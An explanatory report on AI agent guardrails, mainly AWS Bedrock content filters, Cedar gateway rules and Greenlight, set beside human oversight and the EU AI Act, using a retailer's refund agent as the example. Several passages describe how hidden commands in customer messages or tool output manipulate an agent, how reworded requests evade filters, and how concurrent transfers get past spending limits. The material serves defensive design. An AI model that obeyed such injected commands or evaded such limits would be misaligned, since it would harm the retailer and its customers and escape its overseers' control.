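The filter for harmful material is a classifier, an AI model that sorts text into categories. For each message, it rates its confidence that the text contains hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct or a "prompt attack", AWS's name for an attempt to trick the model. The rating for each category is none, low, medium or high. The customer sets a threshold, which AWS calls the "filter strength", for each category. A stronger filter acts on lower confidence ratings, as AWS's *Configure content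 filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows.

| Filter strength | Bedrock blocks text with this confidence | Bedrock allows text with this confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | All levels |
| Low | High | None, low, medium |
| Medium | High, medium | None, low |
| High | High, medium, low | None |

In AWS's example, one statement scores high for hate, medium for violence, low for insults and none for sexual content. With every category set to medium strength, Bedrock would block the statement for hate and violence. At low strength, Bedrock would block it only for hate.

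A classifier can be highly confident about text that is only mildly harmful. It might be sure that "Your packers are idiots" is an insult, but give a low score to a veiled threat that would worry any member of staff, because the wording is unusual. At low strength, the filter could then stop the insult and let the threat through.

The customer also chooses what happens to text above the threshold. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* lists two options, "Block" and "Detect (no action)", the second of which records the finding and lets the text pass. The record includes the category, confidence, filter strength and action, so the retailer can see why the filter flagged a message and count how many it would have blocked at another setting. The governance office can run a new filter in this mode for a week or two before turning on blocking, as it can with its rules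 on models.

### Microsoft's and Google's versions

Microsoft's filter, Azure AI Content Safety, grades harmful text by severity instead of confidence. It rates text as safe, low, medium or high in four main categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A customer's remark such as "I could have strangled the courier" uses violent words, but a severity scale would probably rate it near the bottom. "Medium" therefore means different things on the two platforms, so a company that uses both can't copy its thresholds from one to the other.

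Microsoft and AWS also enforce central control differently. On Microsoft's platform, a team attaches filter settings to each model deployment, and the filter applies them to incoming calls. A governance office can use Azure Policy to check how deployments are configured and refuse those that break its rules. AWS adds the central guardrail to each call, whatever the application team has configured.

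Google's Model Armor is closer to the AWS design. An administrator can set a "floor", a minimum level of filtering, for a whole organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. Model Armor uses confidence levels much as Bedrock does. When two floors conflicted, Google's rules, at least as of 2025, gave precedence to the one set closest to the project, so a project administrator with the right to edit the floor could weaken the organisation's filtering. The governance office therefore has to control who has that right on Google's platform, whereas an AWS account's own guardrail can only make the filtering stricter.

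### "Up to 88%"

When AWS released the central filter, it claimed that Bedrock Guardrails could "help block up to 88% of harmful multimodal content", meaning text and images. AWS repeats the figure on its product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS doesn't give the test material, the filter strength, or the share of harmless content blocked at the same setting on either page. The figure is also a maximum, so a customer's own result could be much lower.

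The missing false-alarm rate is the biggest gap. A filter that blocked every message would catch 100 per cent of the harmful ones and be useless. To judge a filter, a company needs two rates from the same test, at the same threshold:

detection rate = harmful messages blocked ÷ all harmful messages

false-alarm rate = harmless messages blocked ÷ all harmless messages

An independent benchmark would supply both, from messages that people had labelled as harmful or harmless without seeing the filter's verdict. It would also have to use material like the customer's own. Results on violent images wouldn't help the retailer much in judging how the filter handles angry messages in three languages about a late parcel.

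### The filter on 10,000 refund requests

If 50 of the refund agent's 10,000 daily requests contained threats, abuse or attempts to trick the agent, and AWS's 88 per cent held for them, the filter would catch 44 and miss 6. If it also wrongly blocked 2 per cent of the 9,950 harmless requests, it would turn away 199 legitimate requests a day.

The filter then blocks 243 requests in all, of which 44, or about 18 per cent, are harmful. Most of the customers it stops have done nothing wrong, because harmful requests are so rare that the 2 per cent of harmless requests it wrongly blocks outnumber the 88 per cent of harmful requests it catches. If 500 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the same filter would catch 440 and wrongly block 190, and 70 per cent of its blocks would be correct.

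Changing the threshold moves both rates. The table uses the two rates above for the middle setting and invented ones for the others.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Correct share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70% | 0.5% | 35 | 15 | 50 | 41% |
| Middle | 88% | 2% | 44 | 6 | 199 | 18% |
| Strict | 96% | 6% | 48 | 2 | 597 | 7% |

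Moving from the loose setting to the middle one catches 9 more harmful requests and blocks 149 more innocent customers, about 17 for each extra catch. Moving from middle to strict catches only 4 more and blocks 398 more innocent customers, about 100 for each. Whether the strict setting is worth it depends on how much harm a missed request can do. It isn't worth it if the agent would only read a rude word, but it may be if someone could talk the agent into refunding a coat that nobody returned, though an action policy on refunds might be a better way to stop that.

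The retailer can set the filter for each category separately for customers' messages and for the agent's answers. For customers' messages, it could set the insults filter to low, because customers with complaints are often rude, and the prompt attack filter to high. For the agent's answers, it could set the insults filter to high, since a polite agent should never trigger it and a false alarm would do little harm.

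If the prepared message only says that the system can't process the request, 199 harmless customers a day have to find another way to get to their money. With a link to a person in customer service, a false alarm only delays them.

All these figures assume one check per request. If the agent calls the model three times per request, and each check has an independent 2 per cent chance of blocking a harmless request, about 94 per cent (0.98³) of harmless requests would pass all three checks. The filter would then block about 585 harmless requests a day instead of 199. The real number would probably fall between the two, because the three calls contain much of the same text and the classifier is likely to give the same result each time.

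### Measuring it on the retailer's own messages

The retailer can find false alarms by having staff sort the messages flagged in "Detect" mode into harmful and harmless. The middle setting would flag 243 messages a day, which staff could sort in a few hours. They should do this separately for each language and for customers who write in a second language, because one group's rate could be much higher than the 2 per cent average.

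Misses are much harder to find. The 6 missed requests are among the 9,757 that passed, so staff would have to read about 1,600 messages to find one, which would take about four and a half hours at ten seconds each. It is quicker to collect or write several hundred harmful messages and run them through the filter. If the true detection rate is 88 per cent, a test with 300 messages would usually give a result between 84 and 92 per cent. A test with 50 could easily give anything from 79 to 97 per cent, which is too wide a range to tell a good filter from a mediocre one.

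The test messages have to resemble real ones, or the result won't apply to real traffic. People who reword or disguise their requests to evade content filters often get through, so a rate measured on ordinary abuse is likely to be too optimistic for a determined fraudster. The retailer should also keep the test set and rerun it every month or so, since AWS can replace the classifier without changing the guardrail's version number.

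## How do cloud platforms limit what an AI agent can do?

Even a perfect content filter would not stop the refund agent from paying the wrong people. Suppose a customer politely but falsely writes that she returned her coat last week, and the agent replies that her $400 is on its way. Neither message contains anything a filter should block. The harm comes from the payment, which the agent makes by calling a tool.

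A filter also can't guarantee that nobody manipulates the agent. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, doesn't reliably tell them apart. A command hidden in a customer's message, or in a document that a tool returns, can therefore change what the agent does. AWS concludes that a company should treat the model as untrusted. But the model can't move money by itself. It writes a request, such as "refund $400 on order 58213", and ordinary software called an orchestrator carries it out. The company can check the request before the orchestrator carries it out, whatever led the model to write it.

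The retailer could instead put a limit in the agent's instructions, such as "never refund more than $500". This is easy to add, but a hidden command can override it. Checks inside the payment tool are harder to override, but a company with dozens of tools ends up with rules scattered across all of them. AWS also argues that a fixed workflow defeats the purpose of using a model, and that a person who has to approve everything grows tired of approving. However, AWS sells an alternative to these approaches, and its argument against fixed workflows is weak for simple refunds. If most customers only want a different size, the retailer could use the model to read the message and ordinary code to do the rest.

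### Two identities on one refund

The agent signs in under its own identity. At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS announced IAM (identity and access management) for Agents. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*, the service gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts, for example to examine a photo of a torn seam. Separate identities let the retailer see which of the two called the payment service, but they also give security staff more logins to manage. ITPro cites a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 76 per cent of organisations reported sharp growth in identities that belong to software.

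The customer has an identity too. When she signs in, the retailer's login system issues a token, a signed digital statement of who she is, and the agent's software sends it along with each tool call. The agent should be able to do only what both identities allow:

effective access = (what the agent may do) ∩ (what this customer may do)

*Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, shows one way to limit an agent to a single customer's data on a shared system. A small program at the gateway swaps the request's token for credentials that reach only that customer's data. Even if someone persuades the agent to ask for another customer's order, the database won't return it.

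The agent shouldn't hold the payment service's password either. *Govern AI agent tool access with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, a second AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, describes an identity service that manages the credentials for outgoing calls. AWS's rules apply only to traffic that goes through the gateway, so an agent with the password and an open network connection could pay refunds without any checks.

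### The gateway and the refund rule

AWS announced Policy in AgentCore in December 2025. *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (AWS, 2025) describes Policy's checks as deterministic, meaning the same request always gets the same answer.

The gateway refuses every call that no rule permits. When the agent asks which tools exist, the gateway also leaves out any tool the rules would never let it use. If the payment system has a tool for changing customers' bank details, the refund agent won't find it on the list. AWS says this removes the risk that the agent tries to use such a tool. A model could still guess a tool's name, but the gateway would refuse the call.

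Suppose the retailer wants this rule: the agent may refund up to $500, but never more than 30 days after delivery. AWS's open-source rule language is called Cedar. Without some of the standard wording around each rule, the Cedar version looks like this:

```
permit PayRefund
when { amount > 0 && amount <= 500 };

forbid PayRefund
when { daysSinceDelivery > 30 };
```

The symbol "&&" means "and". A "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, regardless of their order. If the governance office writes the "forbid" rules, the application team can't cancel them by adding a broad "permit".

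Rules written in plain language can be misleading. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore tools-up for agentic AI software development* gives the example of a rule that blocks all refunds above $1,000. If a gateway had only this rule, an agent couldn't issue any refunds, because no rule would permit the smaller ones.

With the retailer's two rules in place, the gateway would treat five requests as follows.

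| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for a shirt, 6 days after delivery | Allowed | Within both limits |
| $40 for a shirt, 31 days after delivery | Refused | The "forbid" rule applies |
| $900 for a sofa, 6 days after delivery | Refused | No rule permits the amount |
| A look-up of the customer's order | Refused | No rule permits that tool yet |
| $400 for a coat that is still in the customer's wardrobe, 6 days after delivery | Allowed | Within both limits |

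The retailer would notice the fourth result within minutes, because the agent couldn't work, but it might not notice the fifth for months. Preventing the fifth requires another condition in the rule, such as a warehouse scan of the returned parcel.

A gateway rule on an agent's tool calls is only as reliable as the source of the data it checks. In AWS's examples, a customer's membership tier comes from the signed token, so the model can't alter it, but the details of the tool call come from the model. The refund amount is still safe to check, because the payment service pays the figure that the gateway approved. But if a customer convinces the agent that her parcel came yesterday, the agent may enter "1" as the number of days since delivery, and the rule will accept it. AWS's sample rule against refunds more than 90 days after the order has this weakness, because it reads the order date from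 the tool call.

The retailer can avoid the problem by fetching the delivery date and the warehouse scan from its own records. In the design that HKU SPACE reposted, a program at the gateway adds such information to the request before the gateway evaluates the Cedar rules.

### What happens when a refund needs approval

Cedar can only allow or refuse a request, so the retailer has to build the approval step itself. One way is to give the agent a second tool, "request review", and permit it for refunds between $500 and $1,000. The agent can then ask for the $900 sofa refund but can't pay it. Separate review software makes the payment, using its own identity and permission to pay up to $1,000.

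When the agent asks for a review, its software saves the conversation, the records the agent read and the exact payment it proposes, then pauses the case. The agent continues handling other customers. A saved case uses almost no computing power, so it can wait overnight or over a weekend.

The reviewer needs to see the proposed payment, the rule that required approval, the customer's message, the agent's reasons and the evidence. The order, delivery date and warehouse scan should come directly from the retailer's records. If a customer has manipulated the agent, its summary will probably support the refund, and a reviewer who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice the manipulation. Even with a well-designed screen, reviewers can still develop the approval fatigue that AWS warns about.

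If the reviewer approves the refund, the review software should carry out the saved payment. It shouldn't have the model write the request again, since the model might produce a different amount or order number. It should also check that the customer hasn't got her money back in a shop in the meantime. For reviewed cases, the retailer should count the 30 days to the day of the request, because counting to the day of payment would rule out a customer who asks on day 29 and gets an answer on day 31.

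The retailer also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. Paying out automatically after an hour only delays the payment, while refusing automatically is safer for the retailer but treats customers with valid claims badly. A reasonable setting would pass the case to a second reviewer after four hours, tell the customer about the delay, and hold the money until a person decides. Approvals should also expire, so that nobody can use a forgotten one weeks later.

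The log should contain the proposed payment, the payment that went out, the rule involved and the details of the reviewer's decision, so that an auditor can compare the two payments. It should record timeouts separately from refusals, because otherwise the quarterly figures might count refunds that nobody opened as refused by reviewers.

### Rules about a series of payments

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it would let the refund agent pay $400 ten times for the same order. In summer 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can take earlier calls into account. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) lists four kinds of condition: whether something happened within a period, how often it happened, how many different values it involved, and what the amounts add up to.

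With Dogwood, the approval gate could instead be a rule that lets the agent make the $900 payment itself, but only if a reviewer has given approval within the past hour. The rule must also check that the approval matches the order number and the amount. Otherwise, one approval for a sofa would allow every refund the agent proposed during that hour.

A spending limit can fail if it counts completed transfers instead of requested ones. In an AWS example retold by InfoQ, an agent with a $5,000 limit sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through and the agent moves $6,000. If the rule adds up requested transfers, the gateway refuses the third. However, a transfer that fails at the bank would then still use up part of the limit.

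These rules depend on an accurate history, so the company has to ensure that timestamps are reliable, authenticate each event, and keep each customer's history separate. AgentCore Policy supports Dogwood, but AWS intends the free version of the software for trying out the language, not for live systems. The bigger drawback is that AWS's tools for checking Cedar rules mathematically don't work on Dogwood's conditions about past events. The retailer could use those tools to check its limit on a single refund, but not its daily limit.

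### How automated reasoning checks a rule

Reading through a few hundred rules is a poor way to find out whether two of them conflict. Automated reasoning uses mathematical logic to work out whether a statement follows from a set of rules and assumptions. For example, the governance office may want to know whether the agent could ever pay more than $1,000 without approval. A tester would try $1,001, $2,000 and perhaps a few odd dates. A reasoning program turns the rules into a formula and searches for any request that satisfies both of these conditions:

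the rules allow the request, and its amount is above $1,000

The retailer's "permit" rule allows no refund above $500, so it cannot allow one above $1,000. This proof covers every amount, date and customer. If the application team later adds a rule that gives top-tier customers any refund they ask for, the program will find a counterexample, such as a $1,001 refund for one of those customers.

AWS runs some checks of this kind on Cedar rules when customers write them and again when they attach them to a gateway. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule requires the customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member. Nobody is both, so the rule never permits anything. In another, a rule on bulk discounts excludes limited-edition products, and an editor limits that exclusion to orders of more than 200. The new version allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused, although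 the added condition makes it look stricter. The program reports that the new version is more permissive.

### Greenlight

AWS Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview in December 2026, combines these checks with rule-writing by a language model. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, it works roughly like this:

1. Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations, and the team chooses which to open.
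2. The team selects material such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it.
3. Automated reasoning flags conflicts between rules and finds routes to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and which recorded calls it would block.
5. Greenlight installs the approved rules in the AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source closed environment for running agents.

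Like AgentCore Policy, Greenlight enforces its rules outside the agent. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that it blocks forbidden actions before they run and can propose new rules when the agent gets new tools or data.

The second step may carry past mistakes into the new rules. If the refund agent has spent six months refunding coats before the warehouse scanned them, a model that drafts rules from the logs could propose one that allows this. The customer still has to approve the draft, but it is easy to approve a rule without checking it closely when it matches usual practice.

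Microsoft's gateway limits which addresses the refund agent can call and how often, which would keep it away from an unapproved payment service. But those limits apply equally to a $40 refund and a $4,000 one, so the retailer could cap the amount in the payment tool itself. On Google's platform, corrections to the agent's memory may improve later decisions, but if a judge flags a refund the next morning, the agent has already sent the money. Cedar is open source, so the retailer could reuse its Cedar rules on another cloud if it built a gateway there to run them.

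### What the proof covers

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told the re:Invent audience that mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule, ITWeb reported. Preethi C N, an AWS director, told Millward that Greenlight provides "100 percent enforcement" instead of 99.9 per cent. Shawn Bice, AWS's vice-president of AI services according to UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*, was more careful. He told Computertrends, for its Czech article *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, that a proof holds only for the rules and the system that the organisation has specified and modelled.

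Bice's version is the accurate one. A proof can show that every action the gateway allows satisfies the written rules, but not that those rules express what the company meant. Suppose the retailer's returns policy gives customers "30 days", and the language model drafts a rule that counts from the order date, while the retailer meant the delivery date. A customer whose parcel took 12 days to arrive would have only 18 days left to return it. The rule is consistent, the proof is correct, and the gateway enforces the rule on every call. The misinterpretation happens when the model turns the company's sentence into a formula, before any proof begins.

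Greenlight's preview of recorded calls could expose this mistake, but only if the records include a slow delivery and staff look at the refunds that the new rule would have blocked. They would then find customers who had returned their goods in time. AWS acknowledges a similar limit in a different product, the logical checks on a model's text answers in Bedrock Guardrails. The results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy, according to *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

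Some aims are hard to write as rules. Bice gave Computertrends the example of an airline's AI agent that must never leave a passenger stranded. To turn that into a rule, the airline has to decide whether a passenger counts as stranded after four hours, overnight, or only without a hotel room. The legal and finance departments may disagree. Bice said Greenlight can help find such contradictions but that people have to resolve them. He declined to estimate how long it takes a company to translate its policies into rules.

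A proof that the rules are enforced doesn't guarantee that the data is accurate. If someone scans an empty box at the warehouse, the records will show a returned coat, and a $400 refund will satisfy every rule. The proof also covers only what is in the model of the system. If an engineer gives the agent a second route to the payment service and nobody adds it to the model, the proof will still apply only to the first route.

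According to UA.News, Bice also said that Greenlight should make it possible to check all combinations of an agent's actions within a specified model. When AWS released Dogwood a few months earlier, its mathematical checks did not cover the language's conditions on past events. A customer that relies on a daily limit should ask AWS whether Greenlight's proofs cover it.

### Garman's 35 per cent

Garman's argument for Greenlight began with a calculation. If an agent makes an error in 0.1 per cent of its steps and runs for 1,000 steps, he said, it has "about a 35% success rate". The calculation is

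0.999 × 0.999 × … (1,000 times) = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

So the figure is about 37 per cent. Garman's rounding does not weaken his point, and the assumptions behind the calculation matter more. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step does not change the chance of a mistake in the next. Treating the result as a success rate also assumes that every error ruins the run. The table changes these assumptions while keeping the average at one error per 1,000 steps.

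| Assumption | Share of 1,000-step runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent, and each one ruins the run | 37% |
| Errors are independent, and the agent repairs half of them | 61% |
| Errors come in groups of ten, and each group ruins the run | 90% |

The third case is realistic for some tasks. An agent that misreads an order number at the start may get the next nine steps wrong as a result, while most other runs contain no errors. Other assumptions could lower the figure, such as that customers find and share a trick that makes the agent fail.

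The refund agent takes far fewer than 1,000 steps. If each request takes five steps, about 99.5 per cent of requests (0.999⁵) would go through without an error. At 10,000 requests a day, that still leaves about 50 with errors, so Garman's worry also applies to the retailer because it has so many customers.

Rules at the gateway would reduce that number by blocking errors that break a rule. If they stopped nine out of ten wrong steps in Garman's example, about 90 per cent of the 1,000-step runs would contain no error that got past the gateway. The success rate could be lower, because a blocked step leaves the task unfinished until the agent finds a permitted way to continue or a person takes over. The gateway would also still allow errors that break no rule, such as paying $60 to a customer who should have got $80 or telling someone with a valid claim that she is too late.

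## What can a guardrail settle, and what needs a person?

A guardrail can settle a question if somebody has already answered it in general terms and software can look up the facts of the case, such as whether $900 is over a $500 limit. It usually can't settle whether a coat tore in the parcel or on the customer's bicycle, and no gateway can work out whether the retailer's returns policy is fair.

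### How guardrails and oversight differ

| | Guardrail | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | While the system runs, usually within a fraction of a second | Before release, during a run, or weeks later |
| What people must specify beforehand | The exact condition or, for a content filter, the categories and threshold | Who reviews, for what purpose and with what powers |
| How many cases it covers | Every case that passes through it | As many as staff have time to read, plus totals and trends |
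| What happens to a reason nobody foresaw | It has no effect on the result | The reviewer can weigh it, if the organisation allows that |
| How it typically fails | The same mistake in every similar case | Uneven mistakes, through haste, tiredness or bias |
| Who can justify the result | The people who wrote or approved the rule | The reviewer, and the people who set the policy |

If reviewers spent two minutes on each of the retailer's 10,000 daily requests, they would need about 42 eight-hour shifts a day. The gateway checks every payment, and its limits hold whatever the agent has read. In *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS who works on agent safety, gives the example of two rules, that a refund can't exceed the original purchase price and that each order gets only one refund. Under these rules, the retailer can't pay back more than it took for an order, even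 if a customer manipulates the agent. The retailer therefore knows its largest possible loss in advance, which a team of reviewers couldn't guarantee.

The code in Brooker's post checks the caller's username and that the amount is below $500, but it enforces neither rule. Capping a refund at the purchase price requires the order record, and limiting each order to one refund requires a history of earlier payments.

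The limit of one refund per order can also block valid claims, which its author may not have foreseen. If a customer buys three shirts in one order and returns one on Monday and another on Thursday, the gateway refuses the second refund. A reviewer would see at once that the second claim is valid. TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* recounts a similar example that AWS used at its December 2026 conference, in which a family of four with a newborn has to change flights and needs seats together and its luggage transferred. An experienced clerk can sort this out with a little patience. An airline could write rules for each of those needs, but only after somebody had listed them.

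A gateway also can't make an agent do anything. When the refund agent wrongly tells a customer that she is too late, it calls no tool, so the gateway has nothing to check. Brooker makes a related distinction between careful prompting, which helps an agent succeed at its task, and limits outside the agent, which keep it from doing harm. The retailer could have perfect limits and still turn away 200 valid claims a day. The gateway's log wouldn't show this, so somebody has to read a sample of the refusals.

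A faulty rule makes the same mistake each time, so one correction fixes every later case, while people's mistakes are scattered and harder to trace. Gaube and colleagues cite research in which overseers missed wrong outputs, and other research in which they introduced their own errors and biases.

When a customer asks why she didn't get her money, the log can show which rule applied but not why the limit is $500 rather than $600, so the governance office needs to answer that. A reviewer can explain why he doubted a particular claim, but he can also make up a reason afterwards, which is a good argument for AWS's advice to log the reviewer's reasons with the decision.

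### Three refunds

The $900 sofa is an easy case for a guardrail because the gateway only has to compare the amount with the agent's limit and refuse to let the agent pay. A person would add nothing to that comparison, and a persuasive customer might talk them out of the right answer. The retailer's approval step then passes the request to a reviewer, who decides whether the customer is entitled to the money, so the rule determines only who makes that decision. Gaube and colleagues use "handover" for people taking over when a system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. At the retailer, people take over when a request exceeds the agent's authority, even though the agent might have judged it well.

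In the next case, a customer returns a $300 coat with a torn seam and says it arrived that way. Her photo shows the tear but not when it happened. If the retailer refunds every damaged return, it also pays people who tore their own coats, but if it refunds none, it denies refunds to people who received faulty ones. A model could score the photo, but moving the refund threshold would only change which group loses out.

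A reviewer can look for more evidence by asking when the customer noticed the tear, or by checking whether other buyers of that coat complained about the same seam. According to Gaube and colleagues, the information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and skill to act. They add that an action has to be feasible at that moment. A reviewer who sees only one small photo and the agent's summary also has to guess.

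Sometimes no available evidence will settle a claim, and the reviewer has to decide whether to give the customer the benefit of the doubt. The retailer would do better to set a rule for some of these cases, such as believing customers on any claim up to $100, than to leave them all to whoever is on shift.

The coat return also has to reach the reviewer. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) calls for AI systems to recognise the limits of their knowledge and flag uncertain or high-risk cases for people. But an agent that is confident and wrong won't flag the case. The retailer can avoid relying on the agent's confidence by sending a reviewer every return above $100 that warehouse staff have marked as damaged.

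The last case is a refund for a $40 shirt. The retailer's gateway requires a warehouse scan before any refund and forbids refunds more than 30 days after delivery. Both rules are sensible, but together they mean that the parcel has to travel back within the 30 days. A customer in the city, where the post takes two days, has 28 days to decide whether to return the shirt, while a customer on an island, where it takes 16, has only 14. If both post their shirts on day 20, only the city customer gets a refund.

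Every control has worked here, including the one that AWS's automated reasoning could prove correct. A reviewer at an approval gate would never see the case, because the agent refuses it. If the island customer complained, a reviewer who followed the policy would refuse again, while one with the power to make exceptions might pay. That would help one customer, but the others need someone to change the rule so that it counts to the day of posting.

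### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers, and the sofa and shirt cases belong in different layers. In real-time oversight, a person can stop, change or override a single output before it does harm. Their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient. At the retailer, the reviewer handling the sofa or the torn coat does this kind of oversight.

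Systemic oversight means reviewing how the system behaves over many cases, often over days or weeks, and changing the system or the way people work with it. In a hospital, a designer might notice that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrain the model. At the retailer, an analyst who compared refusal rates by postcode would probably soon notice the pattern among island customers, although no single refusal looks strange.

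Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who orders a model to be retrained based on patients' reports. The retailer's equivalent would check the 30-day rule against consumer law in each country where the retailer sells, and could make the application team change the rule. Gaube and colleagues define this layer as real-time monitoring, which doesn't fit their example very well, since patients' reports take time to collect.

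The layers describe roles, so one person can fill several. A reviewer who overrides a refusal and reports the pattern to the application team is working in two of them. A company can easily forget to organise this reporting. Without it, reviewers at the retailer might make an exception for every islander who complains, and nobody would change the rule. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting these arrangements in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that responsibility would become unclear between two people formally in charge of oversight.

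Guardrails and human oversight overlap in the systemic layer, because people set, test and revise the guardrails. AWS tells its customers to sort an agent's actions by impact and reversibility into those the agent may take alone, those that notify a person and those that wait for approval, and to write the result as Cedar rules. The gateway applies the rules, but the sorting is a judgement, and the right answer isn't always obvious. A mistaken $40 payment does little damage but is hard to get back. The retailer can correct a mistaken refusal the next day, unless the customer needed the money that week or has given up.

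Gaube and colleagues go further for systems in which many agents interact. Real-time oversight may be impossible there, so they suggest "anticipatory oversight", in which people equip the system with guardrails before it goes live. People still have work to do after that. The retailer's $500 limit will be worth less after a few years of inflation, but the gateway will keep applying it. The gateway is still needed, because the analyst who notices this can't stop a $4,000 payment at two in the morning. Kang and colleagues likewise list human authority over critical decisions and machine-enforced policy as separate requirements, and argue that people can't govern effectively without that enforcement.

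### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, focuses largely on "high-risk" systems and requires human oversight of them. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A company that builds a system for its own use can be both.

The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider can build them in, or identify them for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

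- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 requires a person to approve every decision only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With these systems, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

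The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system poses a risk as the Act defines it, suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so a deployer that wanted to delete personal data after three months would have to look closely at data protection law. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Deployers of certain listed systems that make or support decisions about people must also tell those people that they are using one.

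The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones these duties, citing late technical standards and late preparations in the member states. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The Annex III uses, for which the earlier date was 2 August 2026, include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Systems already on the market before the new dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

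The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because refunding returned coats doesn't resemble any of those examples. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the classification depends on a system's purpose and how an organisation uses it, and that calling a system "just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis. If the retailer began using the agent's records to decide who may buy a sofa on credit, it would have to reassess the classification. It should record its reasoning either way.

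A content filter or a spending limit would not meet these articles on its own, because both articles require natural persons to do the overseeing, and Article 26 adds that they need training and authority. The ability to override the system "in any particular situation" also covers situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, and a guardrail can't respond to those. The law also provides for guardrails. According to the preamble, reproduced in *Recital 73* from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it can't override, that it responds to its human operator, and that its overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. A lender with an excellent filter but nobody who could reverse a refused loan would meet only the first of these conditions.

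### Defining limits or approving steps

Most deployments fall outside those articles, and there the company chooses where to involve people. In December 2026 Brooker told Mint that AWS wants people "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", meaning that a company's managers define what its agents may do and which data they may use. "On the loop" usually means that someone watches the system as it runs, but Brooker's managers do much of their work before the agent starts.

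Brooker had made the case for limits earlier in the year, in *Music To Build Agents By* (2026). Companies use agents because agents are persistent and find ways around obstacles. Brooker compares them to the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, which fetches water as ordered and keeps fetching it until the house floods. The broom causes the flood because it has no limit, even though nobody has attacked it and it has understood its order. Brooker expects limits to matter more as models become able to work on longer problems. In the poem, though, the flood stops because the master, a competent person, comes home and intervenes in real time.

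The other argument is that having people approve an agent's steps works badly. It slows down the work the agent was supposed to speed up. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* also reports an argument by Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, that reviewers soon stop paying attention.

Brooker's position assumes that the company can say in advance what it wants to prevent, that the gateway receives accurate facts, and that most of the harm comes from actions beyond the limits. The last assumption is plausible for overpayments but much less so for the island customers, because the limits themselves harmed them. Someone also has to keep revising the limits. AWS has an interest in the argument because it sells the gateway that enforces them, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

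The opposing view is that an organisation owes individual human judgement to anyone seriously affected by a decision. Someone who loses a benefit, a job or a loan may have a reason against the decision that no rule anticipated. On this view, they are entitled to put it to a person who can understand it, change the decision and explain the outcome. The duty would remain even if software made fewer mistakes, because it concerns how an organisation may treat people as well as how often its decisions are right.

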